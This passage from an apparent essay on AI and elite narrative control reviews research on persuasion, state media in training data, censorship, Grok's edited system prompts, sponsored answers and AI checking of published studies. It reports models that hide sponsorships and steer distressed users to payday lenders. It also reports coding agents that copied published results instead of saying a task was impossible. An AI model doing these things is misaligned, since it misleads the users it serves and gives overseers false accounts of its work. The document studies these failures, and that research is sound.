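The researchers disabled pasting to keep AI text out of the human messages, so the debaters had to write every reply from scratch, which gave the AI an advantage. In a real campaign, an industry's staff could paste in prepared paragraphs and would close some of the gap without any AI. The comparison therefore exaggerates what AI would add to an organisation with a good library of talking points, though it may understate what AI would add to a volunteer who has none.

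In the last experiment, the persuaders asked participants to donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, so the decisions were real but very small. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

### From paid participants to the public

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the effect on donations had disappeared for both. Since one conversation with an AI has only a slight lasting effect, anybody who wants to sustain a narrative for years would need to keep talking to people. Hackenburg and colleagues note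 that nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies the effects of AI, thinks it is easier to be persuasive than to get people's attention, and hardest to change a view they already hold. In these experiments, the researchers paid people to type for several minutes. A campaign has to find people willing to do that without pay, and they may not be the people it needs to persuade.

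AI makes writing persuasive messages almost free, but it reduces the total cost of persuasion much less because writing was never the main expense. Simon cites a calculation by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI could persuade a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving of between a quarter and a half is useful to a campaign manager, but it is much smaller than the fall in the cost of statistical analysis. If we ignore inflation and take the estimates at face value, the $13 million that industry groups spent against a climate treaty in 1997 would persuade 130,000 voters by traditional methods and between 173,000 and 271,000 with AI.

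The attention problem is smaller for some elites than for others. A lobbyist often needs to convince only a few dozen legislators and their staff, who already take his calls. A model may be most useful to him for supplying 37 relevant facts before a meeting. The experiments don't test that use, because his audience also hears from his opponents and has people to check what he says. A company whose chatbot people already consult every day doesn't need to buy their attention at all.

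Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to exchange text messages with voters and other members of the public. They think the technology could strengthen those who can afford the best systems, but also that it could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. The second possibility deserves some weight here. The oil industry could hire persuasive people long before AI, so a cheap AI advocate changes more for the households on the other side, which had no advocate. But the AI still has to reach those households, and the industry's money would continue to be an advantage there.

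### Stories that authorities endorse

Conspiracy theories are, however, an odd stand-in for the narratives of elites. Costello and his co-authors define a conspiracy theory as a claim, contrary to the accepted account, that two or more people secretly coordinated to bring something about. But the misleading narratives of powerful organisations often are the accepted account. Somebody who claimed in the 1990s that Exxon's managers had seen good forecasts of warming and had adopted a policy of stressing the uncertainty would have been promoting a conspiracy theory by this definition, but a correct one. The researchers acknowledge that such theories are sometimes true.

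The experiments show that listeners can't easily tell a false claim from a true one during a conversation, and there is no obvious reason they would do better if the model carried a ministry's logo. Other findings may not carry over to that setting. The most encouraging one came from the fourth experiment, in which participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. Models that argued for the theory had much less effect on posting, even when they had changed people's minds just as much. They raised the share willing to post in favour by about nine points at most, which could have been chance.

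Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If that is why, their caution would not protect anyone from a false account that a central bank or a health ministry has endorsed, because repeating such an account is respectable and questioning it makes a person look like a crank.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can calm suspicion when hardly anything is known. One experiment, with 472 participants, ran 3 to 11 days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024. Another, with 1,042, ran about a week after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All the participants suspected that something was being hidden. Those who talked to the model ended up with belief in their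 own theory about 7 points lower than those who chatted about an unrelated topic, and about 6 points lower than those who read a list of the known facts.

The evidence on whether this lasted is mixed. Two months after the first shooting, people who had talked to the model were less inclined to think the truth about a second attempt on Trump would stay hidden. Conversations held after Kirk's murder had no detectable effect on what people believed about a church attack a few weeks later, although they seemed to lower belief in conspiracies in general.

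Very little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on facts than it does with old conspiracy theories. It relied more on open questions, calls for patience while the facts were uncertain, and appeals to trust credible sources. This was good advice, but an oil company in 1990 would have wanted a chatbot to give people roughly the same advice about climate change. Urging caution whenever the evidence is incomplete protects dishonest official accounts as much as it protects honest ones from premature suspicion.

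Truth constraints have the same weakness. GPT-4o could follow the instruction to be accurate because it had been trained on a great deal of mostly sound writing about the moon landings and the Kennedy assassination, and the researchers' fact-checker could confirm its claims by searching the web. A similar model asked about passive smoking in 1998 would have found review articles on both sides in the medical journals, and their quality would not have shown which authors had ties to the tobacco industry. It could have told smokers' families that experts disagreed and still passed every accuracy check.

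## Who decides what an AI system says

A chatbot's answer to a question about passive smoking or a carbon tax depends on the people who chose its training text, decided which answers to reward in post-training, and wrote its system prompt. If the chatbot searches the web, its answer also depends on who wrote the pages it finds, and an advertiser may have paid for a mention. An elite that wants AI systems to repeat its account could try any of these routes, which differ in who controls them and how easily outsiders can detect their use.

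Models from different makers describe the world differently. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models about 3,991 political figures in the UN's six official languages. They first asked each model to describe the person, as an ordinary user might, in a prompt that didn't mention politics. Then they showed the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, on a scale from very negative to very positive.

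Chinese models answering in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favorably than American models answering in English did, and rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists less favorably. Some differences concerned economics; models answering in Arabic, for example, rated advocates of free markets relatively favorably. American models also differed from one another on progressive values. Buyl and his co-authors don't say which models are neutral, and their method can't show whether anybody intended the differences or at what stage they arose.

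### State media in the training text

Developers choose what to train on, but they take much of it from the web, so anyone who publishes enough there has some influence over the resulting model, and governments that run newspapers publish a great deal. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces Chinese state media content into language models through a series of studies.

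The researchers began by searching CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training models, for passages that matched articles scripted or curated by the Chinese state. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, roughly 41 times the figure for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. The training data of commercial models are secret, so the researchers tested those models by giving them the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models supplied the second half 3 to 10% of the time, at least as often as for ordinary web text.

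The researchers then trained a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta that anybody can download, run and train further, on more state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. Some of the effect carried over into other languages. Finally, they asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. In a blind comparison, nine people rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's institutions and leaders 75% of the time. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus were among the models that showed this difference.

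People who write in Chinese may be kinder to Chinese institutions for reasons unrelated to censorship, so the difference between languages is weak evidence by itself. Across 37 countries, models answering in the main local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free, but this is also weak evidence by itself. The training experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled what they added, although they used a small model from 2023. It shows that a fairly small amount of state media can shift a model's answers, and the other studies show that commercial models have probably absorbed some.

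The difference between Chinese and English answers also grew with the size of the model. This is some evidence against the hope that models will become less prone to convenient falsehoods as they get better at prediction, although a model's answers can be favourable in tone without reflecting a false belief.

Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had to cooperate with the Chinese government, or even notice, for this to happen. Users would notice only if they asked the same question in two languages. Waight and colleagues conclude that states and other powerful institutions now have more reason to control the media, because doing so may let them reach AI users as well as readers. A trade association without the power to close newspapers can still publish thousands of free articles on a subject that few other people write about.

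### Post-training under government rules

Governments can control the developers who decide how a model is post-trained. China's 2023 rules require companies to pass a security assessment before offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Companies must also use lawful training data and prevent illegal content, including anything that harms the nation's image, by screening it out and retraining their models. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 services had completed the compulsory registration by November 2025.

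In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the American models less than 3% of the time. DeepSeek, the most advanced of the Chinese models, refused about 36% of the questions and gave completely inaccurate answers to about 22%. The American models and two of the Chinese ones were completely inaccurate 6 to 10% of the time.

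A user who gets a refusal can at least see that something is missing, but other answers gave no such sign. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the blocking of foreign websites and answered that the government manages the internet according to law. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

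Censored training text can't explain all of this. If it did, the Chinese models should have done about as well as the American ones when asked in English, but the language of the question mattered much less than where the model came from. A lack of technical skill can't explain it either, because the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate was the only one released before the rules took effect, but Pan and Xu caution that they only observed the models and can't prove that regulation caused the difference. Because they tested the models from outside, they also can't separate the effects of post-training from those of filters that block an answer after the model has written it.

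Developers elsewhere may give their models political leanings without any order from a government. In 2024 the Centre for Policy Studies, a centre-right think tank in London, asked 24 AI systems about public policy and reported a left-leaning bias in 23 of them, according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*. The result is at least evidence that the systems leaned in much the same direction, though the think tank has its own view of where the centre lies. Their developers may have rewarded such answers, or the models may have picked up the leaning from their training text.

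### Rewriting Grok's instructions

Whoever operates a chatbot can rewrite its system prompt in minutes, and users usually can't see the prompt. The best public record of this kind of control comes from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because xAI changed Grok's prompt repeatedly in 2025 and began publishing it in May.

In February of that year, PolitiFact reports, users discovered that somebody had altered Grok to stop it from naming Musk when asked who spread misinformation. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 one morning and promised that employees would no longer be able to change it without review.

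In June Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this objectively false and wrote that he was working on it, according to Gizmodo's *Elon says he’s working to fix Grok after AI disagrees with him*. Over the first weekend of July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Adolf Hitler, and xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction for a time. Also in July, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation and disinformation. According to WBUR (2025), Musk promised to fix the answer by morning, and it changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns.

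The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the *New York Times* measured the effect of the changes by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. One question was which side had been more violent since 2016. Grok's answer under the May prompt did not pick a side, while its answer under the 6 July prompt was that the left was associated with more incidents. The *Times* also tested a version that xAI sold to businesses without the political instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, so the slant in the public version came mostly from a few sentences in the prompt.

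The questions came from a survey of ideology, and many such questions concern values, so the answer can change without either version being false. But the question about violence has a factual answer, and someone who asked it in June and again in July would have received opposite accounts, stated with equal confidence.

Publishing the prompt makes this kind of control much easier to detect, but it doesn't reveal every influence on a system's answers. When users asked Grok 4, released that July, for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said about it. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* points out that nothing in the prompt told it to do so. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and then looked for the views of its company or owner to match them. xAI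 added an instruction to answer from independent analysis instead. An owner may therefore influence a system's answers without telling anyone to arrange it.

### Pages that a chatbot finds

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so anyone who can publish a page has some control over the answers. AI companies decide how their systems choose and rank pages, but the systems can't choose well when no reliable pages on a topic exist yet.

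In October 2026 a video, probably made with AI, falsely accused James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers linked it to a Russian group known as Storm-1516. More than 850,000 people saw it in its first day, before the social network X suspended the account that posted it. The next morning, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI search summaries repeated the claim. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's centre on foreign influence, describes the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

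Users could have caught one of these errors, because Google's summary cited pages that didn't mention the accusation. But few people open the sources of an answer that seems complete. Brandt calls the underlying problem a data void, a subject that people search for but no reliable source has covered yet. She adds that the Russian group may have benefited from how chatbots work without having targeted them.

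The Talarico video was a fabrication that reporters could refute within days. Data voids can last much longer on dull subjects. Suppose an industry association publishes a study of the cost of an obscure rule on industrial boilers on the morning the government proposes it. For weeks, that study may be the only thing a chatbot can find. The association doesn't need to lie or deceive the chatbot's developer, since the chatbot can accurately report the study's findings. Mobil bought newspaper space to promote the Charles River estimates, but a chatbot can find such a study by itself, and it may leave out who paid for it.

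### Sponsored answers

Advertising is a more direct way to influence what an AI system says. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users but only about 50 million paying consumers, according to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), which gives OpenAI a reason to sell advertisements. It began testing them in January 2026, after Google had already put them in its AI summaries.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) tested what models do when a customer's interest conflicts with a sponsor's. Twenty-three models acted as an assistant on a travel website, with a system prompt that suggested favouring certain airlines without requiring it. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at about half the price. Eighteen recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average,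 the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

The models rarely lied about the flights. They described the sponsored one more warmly, sometimes left out a price that would have made it look bad, and often failed to mention the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the models that favoured the sponsor least, failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98% of the relevant answers. This is paltering again, and here the models did it after only a hint.

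Customers can't easily tell from the quality of an answer that a model has been told to advertise. An earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), found that instructing models to include advertisements lowered their scores on some standard tests by only about 2%.

Customers have an easy defence, which is to ask first for a neutral table comparing the options. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time, and OpenAI's 53%. When the customer asked for the table first, the rates fell to 1% and zero. Writing down both prices evidently made the expensive flight hard to recommend. Yu and Opfer's bar charts helped human readers in much the same way.

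The defence has limits, though. In another test, a user told an assistant sponsored by payday lenders that they were in financial distress. The ten open models mentioned such a lender in 958 of 1,000 answers, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues counted mentions automatically, so a few answers may have advised against the loan, but a check of 30 answers suggested that this was rare. They think that neither price comparison nor better-informed users would solve this problem, and that developers need to address it through safety training.

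These experiments show what models do when instructed to favour a sponsor, but they don't show that OpenAI or Google gives such instructions. They also concern products such as flights, which a user can compare by price. If an organisation paid for its explanation of why wages have stagnated to appear first, a user could ask for the arguments on each side but would have to judge them herself. US regulators treat advertising as deceptive if it misleads consumers into thinking it is independent. That policy fits sponsored flights well, but an organisation that pays to promote an opinion may not be selling anything to consumers.

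### How much a slanted assistant matters

A study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 suggests that people don't discount a slanted AI assistant even when they know about the slant. Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his colleagues asked more than 2,500 people to write short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote alone, while others had an AI assistant that suggested how to finish their sentences. The researchers had instructed the assistant to favour the left's position on the death penalty and genetically modified crops, and the right's position on fracking and votes for people with criminal convictions.

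Afterwards, people who had used the assistant were almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who had not. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the shift also appeared among users who had accepted none of its suggestions. About three quarters of the users thought the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Telling people about the bias, either beforehand or afterwards, made no difference. The suggestions shifted views more than similar arguments presented as ordinary text.

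Half a point out of five is a large effect for a few sentences of help, but the researchers measured it just after people had finished writing, and it may fade, as the effects of persuasive conversations do. But an office worker might use the same assistant every day for years. Nobody has to persuade her to start a conversation about politics, so the difficulty of getting people's attention, which limits political campaigns, hardly applies.

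The failure of the warnings also matters for policy because governments often respond to hidden influence by requiring disclosure. A warning that a company has slanted its assistant may help customers choose another, but in this experiment it did not protect people who kept using the assistant.

### Why Grok contradicted its owner

Musk had more control over Grok than almost any member of an elite has over an information source, but its answers often conflicted with his views. Soon after he launched a new version in February 2025, its answers contradicted him on immigration and diversity programmes and described Democrats as better for the economy than Republicans, according to The Independent's *Musk claimed his AI chatbot Grok would be ‘truth-seeking’*. The July changes only partly worked. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) notes that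 about a third of the answers the *New York Times* tested had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

One explanation is that it is hard to change a capable model's answers on one topic without changing its answers on others. Its training text links opinions with one another, with evidence and with styles of writing. An instruction to be politically incorrect therefore makes the model write like people who describe themselves that way, some of whom admire Hitler. Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar argument about belief in a flat Earth. If they are right, an owner who wants a model to deny one inconvenient fact will either fail or damage its other answers.

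The other explanation is that xAI did it badly. It altered a few sentences at a time, often after Musk had disliked a particular answer, and did so on a public platform where people enjoy provoking the chatbot. "Politically incorrect" is also a very broad instruction. The narrowest recorded change, made in February, appears to have stopped Grok from naming Musk as a source of misinformation until users discovered it.

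Other evidence supports the second explanation for some kinds of steering. Chinese developers have built models that refuse many sensitive political questions but answer most others. The travel assistants favoured particular airlines, and the 2024 advertising experiment found that models with commercial instructions did nearly as well at everything else. In these cases the operator wanted silence or emphasis, and a model can provide either without contradicting anything it has learned. Musk wanted Grok to reject published studies of political violence while still using the same kind of evidence on other subjects, which is much harder.

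Elites mostly need the easier kind of control, since they can mislead people by emphasis alone. The evidence is also skewed toward failures like Grok's, because newspapers would not have reported on a company that quietly and successfully changed how its assistant discusses, for example, corporate taxes.

### Back to the experts, or apart

People disagree about how this will affect public opinion. Some predict that chatbots will restore some of the influence that experts and established media lost to social media. A social network gains from posts that hold people's attention, whether or not they are true. A chatbot's developer also wants attention, but it has business customers who lose money when answers are wrong, and it trains its models on a lot of academic and professional writing. Chatbots' answers therefore tend towards what experts think, and because millions of people ask the same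 few systems, they hear much the same thing.

Even Grok provides some support for this, because it resembled its competitors when it had no political instructions. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that when Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute asked an earlier version about the German elections, the overwhelming majority of the sources it cited were official websites or mainstream, nonpartisan news organisations.

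A return to expert opinion would harm elites whose false narratives experts reject and help those whose false narratives experts share. Exxon's public position in the 1990s contradicted most climate scientists, so a chatbot that repeated the scientists' views would have made that position harder to sustain. Central banks would benefit, because their own economists write much of the research on bond purchases. A chatbot that averaged the published estimates would include any bias in their papers and present the result as the view of the profession. Such a chatbot may also delay the correction of expert errors, since the few people who are right at first will look like cranks to anyone who checks their claims with it.

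The second expectation is that people will settle on rival assistants that confirm what they already believe. Someone chooses an assistant whose answers he likes, and its owner adjusts it to keep him. The assistant then gives him reasons to think the other assistants are biased, so their corrections no longer persuade him. Owners and political movements would compete hardest for people who had not yet chosen, because they are easier to win than another group's loyal users. An elite would need only to own or influence the assistant its supporters used.

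xAI's two versions of Grok fit this expectation in one respect. The company offered a politically adjusted chatbot to the public and a more neutral one to businesses. A business that acts on a wrong answer pays for the mistake, while a voter who holds a wrong opinion about tariffs loses almost nothing by it, as Kahan and colleagues argued about gun control. The market could therefore supply accurate answers about boilers and flattering ones about politics to the same person. But the audits measured how the assistants differ, and didn't measure whether people choose between them for political reasons. Most people also want help with work, recipes and homework, and may simply use whichever assistant does those best.

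The number of independent providers affects both outcomes. With a single provider, a slanted answer reaches everybody and there is nothing to compare it with. Pan and Xu could identify missing answers in Chinese models because American models answered the same questions. For a user who makes such comparisons, independence matters more than the number of providers. Suppose each of three assistants has a 10% chance of misleading her on a question. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that all three mislead her is one in 1,000. If the fault comes from text that all three developers used for training, the chance is still one in ten, and asking more assistants trained on that text won't help. The studies of state media suggest that some faults do come from shared training text.

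With more providers, people who don't want to compare answers are also more likely to find an assistant that agrees with them. Variety therefore protects people from errors that experts share and from a dishonest owner, but makes it easier for them to split into groups with different beliefs.

Open models have a similar double effect. A person who runs one on her own computer can write the system prompt, and no company can change her copy. Researchers can also experiment on it, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama 2. But an open model keeps the biases it learned in training, and it doesn't protect the customers of a business that runs it with its own instructions. The open models tested on the imaginary travel website favoured the sponsor almost as often as OpenAI's did. Open models also make it cheap for a party, a church or a trade association to offer its members an assistant. If 6,400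 documents are enough to change how a model describes a government, many organisations already have enough material in their archives.

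## Checking claims with the same tools

When two assistants contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but finding out which means going back to the evidence. Until recently, that took specialists a long time. *PaperRepro* (2026), which describes a system for automating the work, notes that reproducing 110 social science papers took 347 researchers, and that a project to repeat 100 psychology studies lasted over five years. But an agent that can fit 100 statistical models in 15 minutes can also check someone else's model, so AI makes it easier both to produce slanted analysis and to check claims.

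### How a machine checks a study

Suppose a ministry cites a study that found that a cut in business taxes raised wages by 3%. An AI agent would first download the study's data and code, install the required software, and run the code. If the output matches the paper, the agent has reproduced the result, which means only that the same data and code give the same number. It can then change the authors' choices, for instance by leaving out the largest firms or adding an earlier year, and see how often the 3% result holds. Next, it can check whether the code does what the paper describes and whether the summary matches the results. Finally, it writes a report.

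Each stage can fail. The data may be confidential, or the code may look for folders that no longer exist. If there is no code, the agent has to rebuild the analysis from the text. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) attributes many failures at this stage to choices that papers leave unstated, such as how researchers treated missing answers and whom they excluded. When the agent varies the analysis, it may try versions that no specialist would accept, which makes a sound result look fragile. When it compares text and code, it may mistake a deliberate decision for an error.

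A check may reproduce a paper's results even if somebody invented the data. Failures to reproduce a result are more common than fabrication, and they usually come from incomplete documentation and unreliable software. Whether a check succeeds or fails is therefore weak evidence of whether the researchers were honest.

### Rerunning the numbers

For *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) gave 288 researchers, in 103 teams, seven hours to check a published article during 2024. Some teams worked without AI, and some used ChatGPT as they liked. The rest couldn't read the article or the code themselves, and could only pass the files to ChatGPT and run what it gave them.

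Ninety-four percent of the teams without AI reproduced the chosen results, compared with 91% of teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant and 37% of teams led by ChatGPT. The AI-led teams that succeeded took about three hours on average, more than twice as long as the teams without AI.

Those teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code got 93% of the tasks right, and got every task right for 78% of the papers. For Codex, the figures were 62% and 36%. Codex often gave up when software was missing or a file path was wrong, and about a quarter of the answers it did produce were wrong.

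In both experiments the researchers had already reproduced the results themselves, so the rates measure how well the checkers performed, not how reliable social science is. The papers and rules differed too much to treat the two experiments as a single trend, but other evidence also suggests rapid improvement. On CORE-Bench, an older set of reproduction tasks, the best agent in 2024 solved 19% of the hardest ones. The title of a later paper on the benchmark, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), suggests that scores have since come close to the maximum.

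In the newer experiment, ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and both agents recognised this every time. When the researchers repeated the test and included the published article, which states the results, Claude Code recognised the impossible tasks only 63% of the time and Codex 90%. Otherwise, they tended to copy the expected number from the article instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate it. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a careful user can withhold the article until the agent has its own answer. But someone who reads only the agent's report can't tell whether the agent calculated the number or copied it.

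*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) raises a related doubt about comparing models with human analysts, since a model that agrees with the original study more often than people do may simply have followed the paper more closely. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that subtle changes in a request could lead agents to search for an analysis that confirmed the published result. An organisation could word its requests this way to help its own research pass inspection.

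### Finding mistakes, real and imagined

A number can be reproducible and still wrong, so Brodeur and his co-authors also asked their teams to look for coding errors. They called an error major if it could affect the article's claims, such as merging two datasets incorrectly. Teams without AI found 1.7 major errors on average, teams with ChatGPT as an assistant found 0.7, and AI-led teams found 0.2. The researchers had assigned teams at random, so access to the assistant probably made people worse at finding major errors, perhaps because they read the code less closely.

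On average, teams missed 85% of the known errors. They reported an average of 1.9 real errors of either kind, along with 0.7 false alarms. The main fault of the AI-led teams was that they found so few errors, and they showed no clear tendency to raise more false alarms than the others.

Logical errors may be harder for AI to find than coding errors. The economist Alexis Akira Toda asked several AI models to check four published papers in economic theory, each with an error he had helped identify or correct. He reports in the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), that the best model occasionally produced counterexamples and corrected proofs, but no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. He still thinks a competent person working with a leading model can do better than current peer review. Four papers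 are a small sample, and newer models may already do better.

Agents seem more useful for discovering how much a result depends on its authors' choices. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports a test of ten studies from a leading management journal. Depending on the study, the published conclusion held in all, some or none of the valid analyses. The direction of the effect mostly held, but its statistical significance often didn't. In five of the ten papers, the authors explicitly said the result was robust, but their own data didn't support that claim. The ten papers also said little about the choices that could do most to overturn their conclusions. Each check took an agent hours and cost tens of dollars. For comparison, Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of $365 to reproduce a study from one of ten top economics journals by hand.

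The same method produced a more alarming figure for finance. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) covers 324 papers about 13 natural experiments, which are events such as a change in the law that affect some firms and leave similar firms alone. On average, only 25% of the agents' analyses supported the published claim. Some of this apparent fragility comes from the agents' reconstructions, because they generally didn't start from the original data and code, and they reproduced only 42% of the main estimates they tried to reproduce. A hostile journalist who cited the study as proof that three quarters of finance research is wrong would therefore be creating another misleading narrative. Claims with stronger published statistics did hold up better, which fits the suspicion that barely significant results are the least reliable.

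False accusations become a bigger problem as checking gets easier, because people will check more papers that have nothing wrong with them. Suppose an agent screens 10,000 papers, 5% of which contain a serious error. If it catches 80% of the bad papers and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, it will flag 400 papers correctly and 950 incorrectly, so about 70% of its accusations will be false.

The agent is still useful if a person checks each accusation before anyone publishes it. At $365 each, checking the 1,350 flagged papers costs about $493,000, compared with $3.65 million for all 10,000. Without those checks, the agent cheaply produces plausible complaints about good research. A company that disliked one of the 9,500 sound papers could look for it among the 950 that were wrongly flagged.

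### Asking Grok whether it is true

Many people ask a chatbot whether something they have just read is true, though few will ever rerun a study. On X, they can ask publicly by tagging a chatbot in a reply. According to Indicator, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after X integrated it.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers nearly 1.7 million English-language fact-check requests that users made to the AI tools Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 53% of the time. In 14% of cases, one rated the post true and the other false.

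*@Grok Is This True?* also compares the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 55% of the time and Perplexity 58%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. The bots therefore did worse than the professionals, but the professionals disagreed with one another more often than their confident verdicts suggest. Versions of Grok that developers connect to their own software came closer to the 64% rate than the public bot did. Like the tests of Grok's political slant, this suggests that the free version may be a poor guide to what the technology can do.

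Both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, and both bots rated more of the Republican posts inaccurate. Earlier studies using professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people found the same difference in accuracy. But even if every verdict is fair, the people who choose which posts to check also influence which side receives more public corrections.

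The bots did badly on breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting verdicts. During the war, a false claim spread that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. NewsGuard put the claim to 11 leading chatbots six days after it appeared, and six of them repeated it as fact. The Grok and Perplexity accounts on X also rated it true, and Perplexity cited "multiple credible reports".

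Some of the errors harmed particular people. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* lists several, including one in which Grok invented a criminal history for a suspect in an Idaho shooting and another in which it misidentified an Indian journalist as an opposition spy.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. The models had to choose among six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and did poorly until the researchers gave them selected evidence. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding reliable evidence. If so, an elite that controls the available evidence also has some control over the models' ratings.

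### Analysts that people could trust

Some people expect AI to do much more than label posts. They imagine "AI intellectuals" that would do the work of policy analysts, think tank researchers and newspaper commentators better than people do. They argue that popular commentators often succeed through confidence and self-promotion, and are seldom tested for accuracy. Good commentators, they say, rely mostly on public information and careful thought, which a machine could also use.

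Users could also give an AI tests that most columnists would refuse to take. They could score it on thousands of forecasts, ask it to predict what particular experts will conclude after studying a question, or ask it the same question in several forms and check whether the answers agree. People could then rely on it as far as its record justified, starting with small questions and moving on to larger ones.

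Such an analyst could make deception a bad investment without catching every case. Suppose a firm gains $10 million if the public believes a misleading study and loses $30 million if someone exposes it. If p is the chance of exposure, the firm's expected gain in millions of dollars is

10(1 − p) − 30p = 10 − 40p.

The firm can expect to profit from the study only if p, the chance of exposure, is below 25%. If reliable checking raised p from 5% to 30%, the firm's expected gain of $8 million would become an expected loss of $2 million, even though most misleading studies would still go undetected.

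The $30 million is the doubtful part of this calculation, because it depends on customers, voters or regulators punishing a firm when someone exposes it. Supporters of the idea concede that accuracy adds little to popularity and may even reduce it, and that people make many bad decisions despite having the right advice, because of stubbornness or conflicts of interest. They expect trust to grow slowly.

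A good record on one kind of question may also not justify trusting an analyst on another. An analyst can build a record on elections and commodity prices because the outcomes become known, but not on most of the questions behind misleading economic narratives, such as the long-run cost of a carbon tax. Its record elsewhere would be some evidence that it reasons well, but a developer or government that wanted to mislead people could slant only the answers that can't be tested. The more people trusted the analyst, the more an elite would gain by doing this.

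### What an outsider can't check

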